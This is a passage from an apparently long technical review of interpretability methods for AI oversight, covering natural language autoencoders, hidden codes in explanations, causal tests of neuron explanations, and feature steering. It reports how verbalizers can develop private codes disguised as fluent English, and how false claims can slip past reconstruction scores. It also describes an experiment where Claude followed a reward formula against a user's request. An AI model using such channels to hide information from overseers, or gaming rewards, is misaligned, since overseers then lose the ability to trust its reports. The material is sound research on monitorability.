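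In the user study, participants wrote three phrases that should activate a feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. For 9 of 12 features, they separated the two kinds at least as well with semantic regexes as with English. They had received only a short introduction and one example, and they asked more questions about the English explanations. Boggust and colleagues see this as evidence that specialised training isn't needed. But the participants were AI experts from the researchers' own institution, so the study doesn't show how hard the notation would be for a nurse or a bank clerk who has to oversee an AI system.

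Semantic regexes are also somewhat vague, because their category names are ordinary English words. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could reasonably expect the feature to fire on the word "guitarist". Models also sometimes misunderstand the notation, so the scorer could misread an explanation that a person reads correctly.

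A real program would avoid these problems, since it gives the same answer whoever runs it. Overseers who can't read code could still run it on their own examples. Huang and colleagues used a program to check explanations about spelling, where the rule is easy to write down. Nobody knows how to write such a program for "statements the speaker knows to be false". It would have to query a language model about whether the speaker knew the statement was false, and the overseer would again depend on how that model interprets the question.

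## Explanations trained so that a model can decode them

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. The first model's reward depends on how well the second can decode its text. Ordinary explainers usually get no such feedback, which was the best reason to think they wouldn't develop a private code. NLAs are therefore the hardest test of the third premise, that a person gets the same information from the words as the model does.

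*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the NLA method at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA explanation describes a single activation, which here means the full list of numbers at one layer of the subject model for one token. The feature explanations in earlier sections each describe one unit across many texts.

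### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a final trained step turns its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

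With *h* for the real activation, *z* for the explanation, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This is the average squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The team scales every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters.

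Plain copies of the subject model can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The team cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a history text that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to complete the dynasty's name. The verbalizer then learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. Claude was given only the texts, so its lists are guesses about what the subject model represents.

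Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations and receives a reward for each one equal to the negative of the reconstruction error, so wording that leads to a good reconstruction becomes more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time, so each model adapts to the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

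$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing that average every time gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What keeps the explanations in English

The reconstruction error doesn't require *z* to be readable or related to the content of *h*. The verbalizer writes in English because the warm start trains it to, and because a KL divergence penalty then discourages it from moving far from the word probabilities it had at that point. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen this in their later runs, but they think enough training would probably eventually produce a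 hidden code.

Neither safeguard makes the explanations true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started one NLA on implausible claims. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, versus 0.70 for a normal NLA. A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, versus 7.6% for the normal one. The normal NLA had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning made its claims less plausible while improving reconstruction. Nobody checked the judge against people, so the percentages may be off. But the two NLAs produced very different explanations of the same kind of activations with almost the same FVE, so FVE can't be what makes an explanation believable.

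### Looking for a private code

If the two models used a private code, rewording an explanation should stop the second model from decoding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, changed the order of their passages and translated them into French. FVE fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training. FVE fell much more when they shortened explanations to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

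Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a similar test on the NLA that Anthropic's team released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On Dingeto's scale, a mismatched activation scores 0 and a perfect score is 1.

| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
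| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Like a reader of ordinary English, the reconstructor needs the content words but mostly doesn't need the verbalizer's exact choice of them.

Denamganaï had another model rewrite 60 explanations without changing their claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a different activation's explanation would. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and those rewrites can't be identified from their wording. The rewriter was also a Qwen model, so this test could miss a convention that Qwen models share, just as two Google models shared an odd use of "lack".

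Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. Dingeto trained small models from scratch on stories made from a template, so the right description of each story was known exactly. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the explanation put Mia at the market with a mirror, but it still scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, while changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was getting information from "market" and "mirror" that was unrelated to what those words mean.

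All five standard runs developed such codes, even though the warm start had used correct descriptions. Dingeto then gave the explanations to a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer. In the parts of the story that carried a code, the share of words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

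An overseer who read the fluent sentence about a market would have been misled, so the explanations were a code in plain English, which had seemed very unlikely for separately trained models. However, the models in the experiment had never learned ordinary English, and each part of a story had only 8 to 20 possible words. In large models, the meaning of "market" is much more firmly fixed. Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. In its explanations, 48% of the words affected the reconstruction, but only 6% were true.

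Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject model itself so that a simple linear classifier (a probe) can read chosen facts from its activations. The codes then disappeared from the story models, and the share of true words on Pythia rose to 44%. The remedy only covers facts chosen in advance, and the developer has to apply it while training the subject model.

None of these tests involved people. The closest to a human check was by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a language model to grade whether explanations showed that Claude suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time. So people and a language model can interpret NLA text similarly on at least one question. But the language model that did the grading wasn't the reconstructor, and the two people were experts on the method.

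### Finding the right activation and describing it correctly

An explanation can be free of private codes and still be wrong. Denamganaï separates two abilities that a good score might suggest. Identification is picking out the activation that an explanation belongs to, and discrimination is telling true from false accounts of the same activation. NLA training rewards only identification, because it never compares two accounts of one activation.

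NLAs are very good at producing explanations that identify the original activation. Denamganaï cites Chalnev, who independently developed nearly the same method. In 95.7% of Chalnev's cases, the explanation was enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to explanation and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

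To test both abilities, Denamganaï used the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on 40 real conversations, with the reconstructor as the overseer. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation and chose the account whose activation was closest to the real one. It chose the correct account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations. When the alternatives differed from the correct account by a single claim, it chose correctly 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 conversations in this part of the test, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%.

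One of the conversations shows how a false claim gets through. The explanation makes nine claims, one of which is that the user is asking about trademark compliance. The rival replaces "trademark" with "copyright" and leaves the rest alone, so it has one false claim and eight true ones. On average, the reconstruction from an original explanation is about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Adding Denamganaï's average for each kind of change gives these scores, where a cosine of 1 would be a perfect match:

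| Text the reconstructor reads | Angle from the real activation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 22.00° | 0.9272 |
| One claim made false | 22.06° | 0.9268 |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 23.78° | 0.9151 |
| Another conversation's explanation | 45.86° | 0.6964 |

The false version scores higher than the accurate paraphrase. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the reconstruction ends up barely further from its target. An overseer who saw only the score would have no reason to doubt the word "copyright".

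The reconstructor had advantages that no human overseer has. It had trained with the verbalizer, and the test compared its output with the real activation. But a person could read the conversation and see at once that it was about trademarks. Denamganaï didn't test a reader of the conversation, although the conversation could expose every false claim.

The 60.2% also depends on an assumption that the original explanations were true. Dingeto reports a false-claim rate of about 75% in a random sample of explanations. If three quarters of the claims Denamganaï altered were already false, most comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would score only 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. The two studies used different texts, so the share of false claims in Denamganaï's could be much lower, but we can't tell from the 60.2% alone how badly the reconstructor separates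 true claims from false ones. The angles are better evidence, because even if only a quarter of the original claims were true and the other changes had no effect on average, making a true claim false would add only about a quarter of a degree.

### Checking one claim at a time

NLA explanations often get the subject right and the details wrong. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), shows an explanation that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that doesn't contain it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show the explanation of a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The explanation correctly mentions a Korean language programme but places it at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

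Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims in NLA explanations against the original texts. It found that a substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading NLA explanations for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

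The team also deleted claims one by one and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse than deleting false ones did, which suggests that a claim's truth helps the reconstruction somewhat. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a score that rewards closeness to the topic would produce this same order, because true claims are usually closest. The differences were noisy in single texts, so deletion isn't a reliable way to check an individual claim.

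Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA by changing each one to a false alternative. The reconstruction score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them. With a stricter or looser threshold, the figure ranged from 1.6% to 4.2%. The high score of 0.84 therefore provides almost no evidence for the other 98% of claims, though they may still be true, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction.

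The 2.1% is a lower bound. In a control test, a related method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims as often, the true figure would be closer to 8%. That is still low, probably because the activations contain few of these details. A probe was about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer has learned to write several detailed passages about every activation, whether or not the activation contains those details.

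The score also fails against someone trying to deceive the overseer. In tests on Pythia, Dingeto replaced true words with false ones. Choosing the false word that kept the score highest made the penalty about 87% smaller than choosing a false word at random.

Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and, in a short final phase, had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm on most other tests. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. One described the Korean notice as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be wrong but gives an overseer less information. The judge could only check claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner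 state.

Training for longer doesn't solve this either. Across 12 runs, scores on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved mathematics problems and when the author of a text had lived, even though reconstruction kept improving. An overseer who picked the NLA with the best reconstruction score could therefore miss a more useful one.

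### Whether the verbalizer only restates the input

The text-inversion objection is that a verbalizer can write a convincing explanation by working out what text the subject model was reading and restating it. An overseer would then learn nothing from the explanation that they couldn't learn from the text.

There is good evidence that NLAs do some of this. The warm start trains them on what are essentially summaries of the text. Denamganaï reports that Anurin found the released NLAs to be largely summarisers, and that one model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbalizer, with some loss. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations shared 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text on average, which is not much copying. The average rose to 11.2 in a variant that read activations from 12 positions at once.

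Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that an NLA can't copy everything, because its explanations are under 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. It could still summarise them. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the original text instead of the explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. This drop may overstate how much explanations add, because the reconstructor had only learned to read explanations. When Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text alone, it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for their 12-position NLA. The measures and models differ, but a large part of Dingeto's gap may be due to unfamiliar input.

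A better test keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested models fine-tuned with other researchers' method to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, one for each secret word ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). The explanations came from the original models' verbalizers, with no further training. At positions where all three versions of a base model read the same text, the explanations named the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time. They named another version's word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that restating the text can't explain.

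In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The verbalizer's descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's question, where the text is the same in every conversation.

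Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave verbalizers activations that no text had produced. With word vectors, taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". They did the same kind of arithmetic with the activations of four models. At the position of the word itself, the explanation named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. Some of these answers could have come from association, since "woman" might suggest "queen" without any arithmetic. But when they kept only the cases in which the added word never led to the answer by itself, the rate was still 77% to 82%.

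Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. It usually did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, but Qwen couldn't report them when asked. An overseer with a more capable assistant might therefore get the same information without an NLA.

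The objection may apply to most of an ordinary explanation, but it doesn't apply to everything an NLA writes, since the secret words came from the activations. Even in the secret-word experiments, the word appeared at only 14% to 27% of positions, and an overseer who didn't know it would have to pick it out from many invented details. Looking for words that recur at several positions would help.

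### Claims about what an activation is for

Overseers would mostly use NLAs for claims they can't check against the text, such as what the model is planning or why it is about to give a certain answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two such claims by editing explanations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation.

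With a strong enough push, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often rhymed with "mouse" and "house" instead. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing Claude's activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect in this model, but it worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

The rhyme edit inserts the word the team hopes to see, so it might have made "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Their other experiment avoids this problem because the edit didn't mention which answer to give. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and applied the resulting difference to the activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after a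 random change. However, Claude's behaviour in this set-up depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affect what the model does, but question what the edits show about the explanation. An edit would work whether the activation encoded a belief about the reward or just represented the instructions. They separate the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that characterises what it does. Their example is an explanation that an activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If the rest were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed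 the reconstruction.

This is an argument, not an experimental result. Denamganaï's results fit it, but both they and the deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concern claims about the text. Activations might encode purposes more clearly than names and places, in which case the score would be a better check on claims about purpose. Nobody has measured this, because doing so would require knowing the model's purpose independently.

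Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report the two parts separately and mark every claim about purpose as a hypothesis until it has passed a test on the subject model. The reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy to run. In the bad-news example, a researcher could edit the clause about softening, add the resulting change in the reconstruction to the activation, and see whether the model becomes blunter.

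## Whether the explanation says what the feature does in the model

The fourth premise is that an explanation describes what a feature does in the model. Simulation, detection and fuzzing only test how well the explanation describes when the feature fires, so the feature's effect has to be tested separately.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between information a neuron encodes and information the model uses. A neuron encodes a concept if its activation shows whether the concept is present. The model uses that information if changing the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. For example, a car's fuel gauge encodes how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle up won't take the car any further.

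An overseer can use the feature "statements the speaker knows to be false" as an alarm knowing only what it encodes. To stop the model from lying by switching the feature off, the overseer also needs to know how the model uses it.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two runs

Huang and colleagues used a method called an interchange intervention to test whether a model uses a neuron in the way its explanation suggests. Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years", and the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. Then the researcher reruns the 2023 prompt with the neuron set to the recorded value, changing nothing else. If the model now answers 2001, the neuron carries the year from the question to the answer. If it still answers 2024, the neuron has no such role in this task,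 even if it reliably fires on years.

The model must be able to solve the task perfectly, or a wrong answer might only mean that it can't do the task reliably. A swap that works in even one task is strong evidence for the explanation. A failed swap is weaker evidence against it, because the model may use the neuron in some task nobody has tried.

The experiment covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. In one task, the model had to name a country's capital. In another, it had to continue "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with the verb in the past tense. Because a concept may involve many neurons, the researchers swapped groups of them, from 1% of a layer to the entire layer, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

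Huang and colleagues chose the groups of neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, and by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant tokens in the test inputs. Groups chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they beat random groups but did far worse than groups chosen by activation. The researchers conclude that someone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit might as well pick neurons at random.

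One defence of the explanations is that single neurons are the wrong unit, and Huang and colleagues agree that they probably are. They found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected, and in the middle and later layers they had to swap several consecutive layers to see an effect. Even a perfect explanation of one neuron would have failed this test if the model represents the concept across hundreds of neurons.

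Using neurons as the unit can't be the whole problem, because all three methods chose from the same neurons and one did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively on the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of the effect.

The method that worked also used only inputs, not the neurons' effects on the output, and it still found the neurons that mattered. This suggests that an accurate account of when neurons fire can be a good guide to their effect, and that GPT-4's explanations failed here partly because they had low precision and recall. The comparison was a little unfair to those explanations, since the activation method could use the same inputs as the test. Still, the experiment is better evidence against GPT-4's explanations than against explaining features by their inputs.

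### Running the model on simulated activations

The ablation score that Bills and colleagues tried is also a causal test, because it runs the subject model on simulated activations. Atkinson and Feucht write it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the model's normal set of next-token probabilities on text *x*. Neuron *n* takes the simulated values *s*(*x*) in the numerator and stays at its average value μ in the denominator. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. AvgJSD is its average over the tokens of the text.

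If replacing the neuron's activations with their average shifts the output by 0.020, and replacing them with the simulated values shifts it by 0.005, the score is 1 − 0.005/0.020, or 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that shifts the output as much as the average does scores 0, and one that shifts it more has a negative score.

Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team found the ordinary simulation score to be a reasonable proxy for this one. This gives some support to the fourth premise, because it means explanations with high scores tend to preserve what the neuron contributes to the output.

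A high ablation score doesn't mean that an explanation describes what a neuron contributes to the model's output. If a simulator perfectly predicts the activations of OpenAI's full-stop neuron from the words "full stops", replacing the real activations with the simulated ones changes nothing, so the ablation score is 1 whether the neuron signals a capital letter or counts sentences. The score gives more weight to mistakes that affect the output, but the explanation still only has to predict when the neuron fires.

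Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the same kind of replacement on thousands of features at once. In one layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced the feedforward network, the part that contains the neurons, with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the network's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 features, with 32 active on any token. They gave Llama 3 8B each feature's explanation and a passage of text, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. They then fed these predictions into Pythia in place of the real activations.

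Llama predicted activity far too often, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled its predictions for each feature to match the overall distribution of the real activations. Even with the rescaled predictions, the model predicted text about as badly as when they set the transcoder's output to zero. Predicting that every feature was inactive, without using the explanations, would have worked almost as well. A similar test with an SAE gave similar results. Paulo and Belrose called the outcome "mostly negative" in their later work on finding the odd passage out.

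They blame low specificity, which is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly calls inactive. Even a specificity of 99% would produce about 327 false alarms among the 32,736 inactive features, ten times the number of features that are really active. They observed a specificity of around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token, or roughly 200 for every feature that should be active. The rescaling removed many of the false alarms, but also many of the correct predictions.

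Two details of the experiment are more favourable to scores. When the researchers replaced only some of the features, choosing those whose explanations had the best detection scores did less damage than choosing at random. The rewritten model also did better than zeroing when the rescaling matched the real distribution more closely. Paulo and Belrose expect more calibration data to have the same effect, but they had already made 327 million predictions, and making ten times as many was too expensive.

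The failure also matters less to most overseers than it might seem, because an overseer with access to the model can compute the real activations instead of guessing them from 32,768 explanations. The result is a problem mainly for the more ambitious idea of replacing a network with a readable description of it. Someone looking at a single active feature has more need to know what effect its activity has in the model, and an explanation can pass any of these replacement tests without describing that effect.

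### Explaining a feature by its effect

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature has no simple explanation in terms of inputs because it fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and such places have little else in common. Its effect can be described in one word, but its detection score is only 0.6, so anyone filtering features by score would probably discard it.

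To explain such features, they showed an explainer what happens when someone turns the feature up. The explainer got ten prompts, each with a list of the tokens whose probability had increased most, and summarised what the feature promotes. They then scored the summary with a method called intervention scoring. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up, and a scorer judges how well the explanation fits each continuation:

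$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\log p(z \mid g)\,\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *z* is the explanation, *i* is the text written with the feature turned up and *g* is the text written without that change. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and *p* is the probability it gives to the explanation as the next words. If the explanation is "reputation" and its probability rises from 0.1% after *g* to 1% after *i*, the prompt contributes log 10, or about 2.3.

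Turning a feature up far enough makes a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features only at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention changed the next-token probabilities. Features from a trained SAE scored higher than directions from an SAE with random weights, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

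The intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Features whose inputs were easy to explain tended to have effects that were a little harder to explain, so a high fuzzing score is no reason to expect a feature to have a clear effect. This doesn't show that the ordinary explanations were wrong about effects, because the fuzzing score used an explanation of the feature's inputs and the intervention score used a separate explanation of its effect.

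Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, ran the missing comparison and tested ordinary explanations on effects. They looked at features in four language models, and compared three ways to obtain an explanation:

- The standard method gives the explainer the inputs that activate the feature most.
- Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. The result is a list of the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. This takes a single multiplication and no text at all.
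- Token change turns the feature up on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature set to several strengths, then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, was given the explanation and the three sets of texts and was asked to pick the set produced with the explained feature. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for SAEs on the feedforward layers and on the residual stream, the running total that the model's layers read from and add to.

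| SAE features from | Standard | Vocabulary projection | Token change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feedforward | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, feedforward | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

The 95% margins of error are two to three points. On Gemma, the explanations based on effects were clearly better. On the other three, the differences are small enough to be noise, and in two cases vocabulary projection did slightly worse than the standard method. All the scores are low, which is more striking than the differences between them. If the judge recognised the right texts for some Gemma features and guessed for the rest, the standard explanations were informative for about 24% of features, and vocabulary projection for about 35%. On GPT-2's feedforward features, the standard explanations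 were no better than guessing.

Part of this must be due to the test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy, and a judge could miss a real effect in a dozen short texts. Some features may also have no effect that anyone could recognise in 25 tokens.

For neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they also tested a second set of standard explanations from the research lab Transluce, which had written several candidates for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. Selecting by simulation score improved results on the input test, which checks whether sentences written from the explanation activate the neuron more than unrelated ones do. The pass rate rose from 85.6% to 89.8%. On the output test, the selected explanations still did worse than the ones based on the neurons' effects.

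The two kinds of explanation are often related, though. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared standard explanations with vocabulary projections for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B:

| Relation between the two explanations | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The effect is a more general version of the inputs | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

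The comparison included only explanations that had passed both the input and the output test, so input and output explanations probably match less often for features in general. In one case where the two made sense together, the feature fired on text about business and competition, and turning it up made the model write about war, because the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An overseer who had only the input explanation would expect turning the feature up to produce more text about business, not war.

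The explainer did best when it was given both a feature's activating examples and its vocabulary projection. For the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, adding the projection to the examples raised the pass rate on the input test from about 57% to 67%, so information about a feature's effect also helped the explainer describe what activates it.

People may find it harder to check a feature's effects on the output than the inputs that activate it. When six graduate students rated explanations of 100 features, they also preferred the standard method for inputs and vocabulary projection for effects, but their preference for vocabulary projection was weaker than the automated test had suggested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that people struggle to notice small shifts across many texts. In a separate check, the model judge was better than human annotators at matching explanations to the altered texts.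 An overseer can quickly see that a feature fires on the word "Wednesday", but may need a model's help to verify that it makes the writing slightly more formal.

### Features that are easy to recognise but steer badly

Steering means turning features up or down to change what a model writes, and it is the most direct use an overseer could make of an explanation. People who steer with SAEs typically pick a feature because its explanation, written from the inputs that activate it, names the concept they want. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines why this often works poorly.

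They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the tokens the feature fires on most strongly that are also on this list. The output score measures how much the feature promotes the list. The researchers turn the feature up while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With *r* for that token's rank, *p* for its probability and |*V*| for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

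$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is *P* with the feature turned up minus *P* without the intervention.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 2,600 features of Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 of Gemma 2 9B. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two, and few scored high on both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third tended to have near-zero input scores and high output scores. In the layers between, both scores were low. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, so turning them up did almost nothing to promote the tokens on their own list.

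One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. The explanation "the word 'primary'" would probably do very well in simulation. But the feature's output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it is amplified, the model continues "She saw" with a girl whose hair is a mess.

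The "primary" feature is working normally. The model behaves as if the last word had been "primary", and the natural next word is "school". So the explanation correctly describes the information the feature carries, and the model does use that information. But a feature for a concept doesn't necessarily make the model talk about that concept. A feature for false statements could work like this too. Turning it up might make the model respond as if it had just read one, perhaps by correcting it.

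A low output score also doesn't show that a feature is useless to the model, because early features can act through later ones and the score counts only the direct promotion of 20 listed tokens. The input score doesn't measure explanation quality either. A feature that fires on descriptions of grief and promotes the word "sorry" would have an input score of 0, although "descriptions of grief" might predict its activations very well. The points near the axes therefore show that features usually respond to one set of words and promote another, but not how often a good explanation of the inputs would mislead someone about the feature's effect.

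The steering results come closer to showing what a feature does in the model. Without filtering, the texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the intended concept, fluency and following instructions, filtering raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These are gains of 86% and 21% over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but relative to the benchmark's published figures of 0.191 and 0.140. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, so an overseer who only wants to change what a model writes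 about may not need a feature.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about choosing features by their activations. It tested the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activations track a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, the top-ranked features weren't the best choice. Adding features that point in a direction similar to that of a probe for the behaviour looked promising, because those features steered about equally well. The study ranked features by activation statistics and used no explanations, but an explanation written from activating examples also leaves out how the feature affects the model's output.

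An overseer can test the effect of a single feature without any new theory. To test a feature explained as "statements the speaker knows to be false", the overseer could turn it up and down while the model answers customers, count the false answers, and do the same with random features at equal strength. Researchers ran tests of this kind when they edited NLA explanations and applied the resulting change to the model.

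### High scores on untrained models

All of these results concern models that have learned something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what scores look like when there is no learned computation to explain. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each with several altered versions:

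- one with every parameter replaced by random noise of the same average size and spread,
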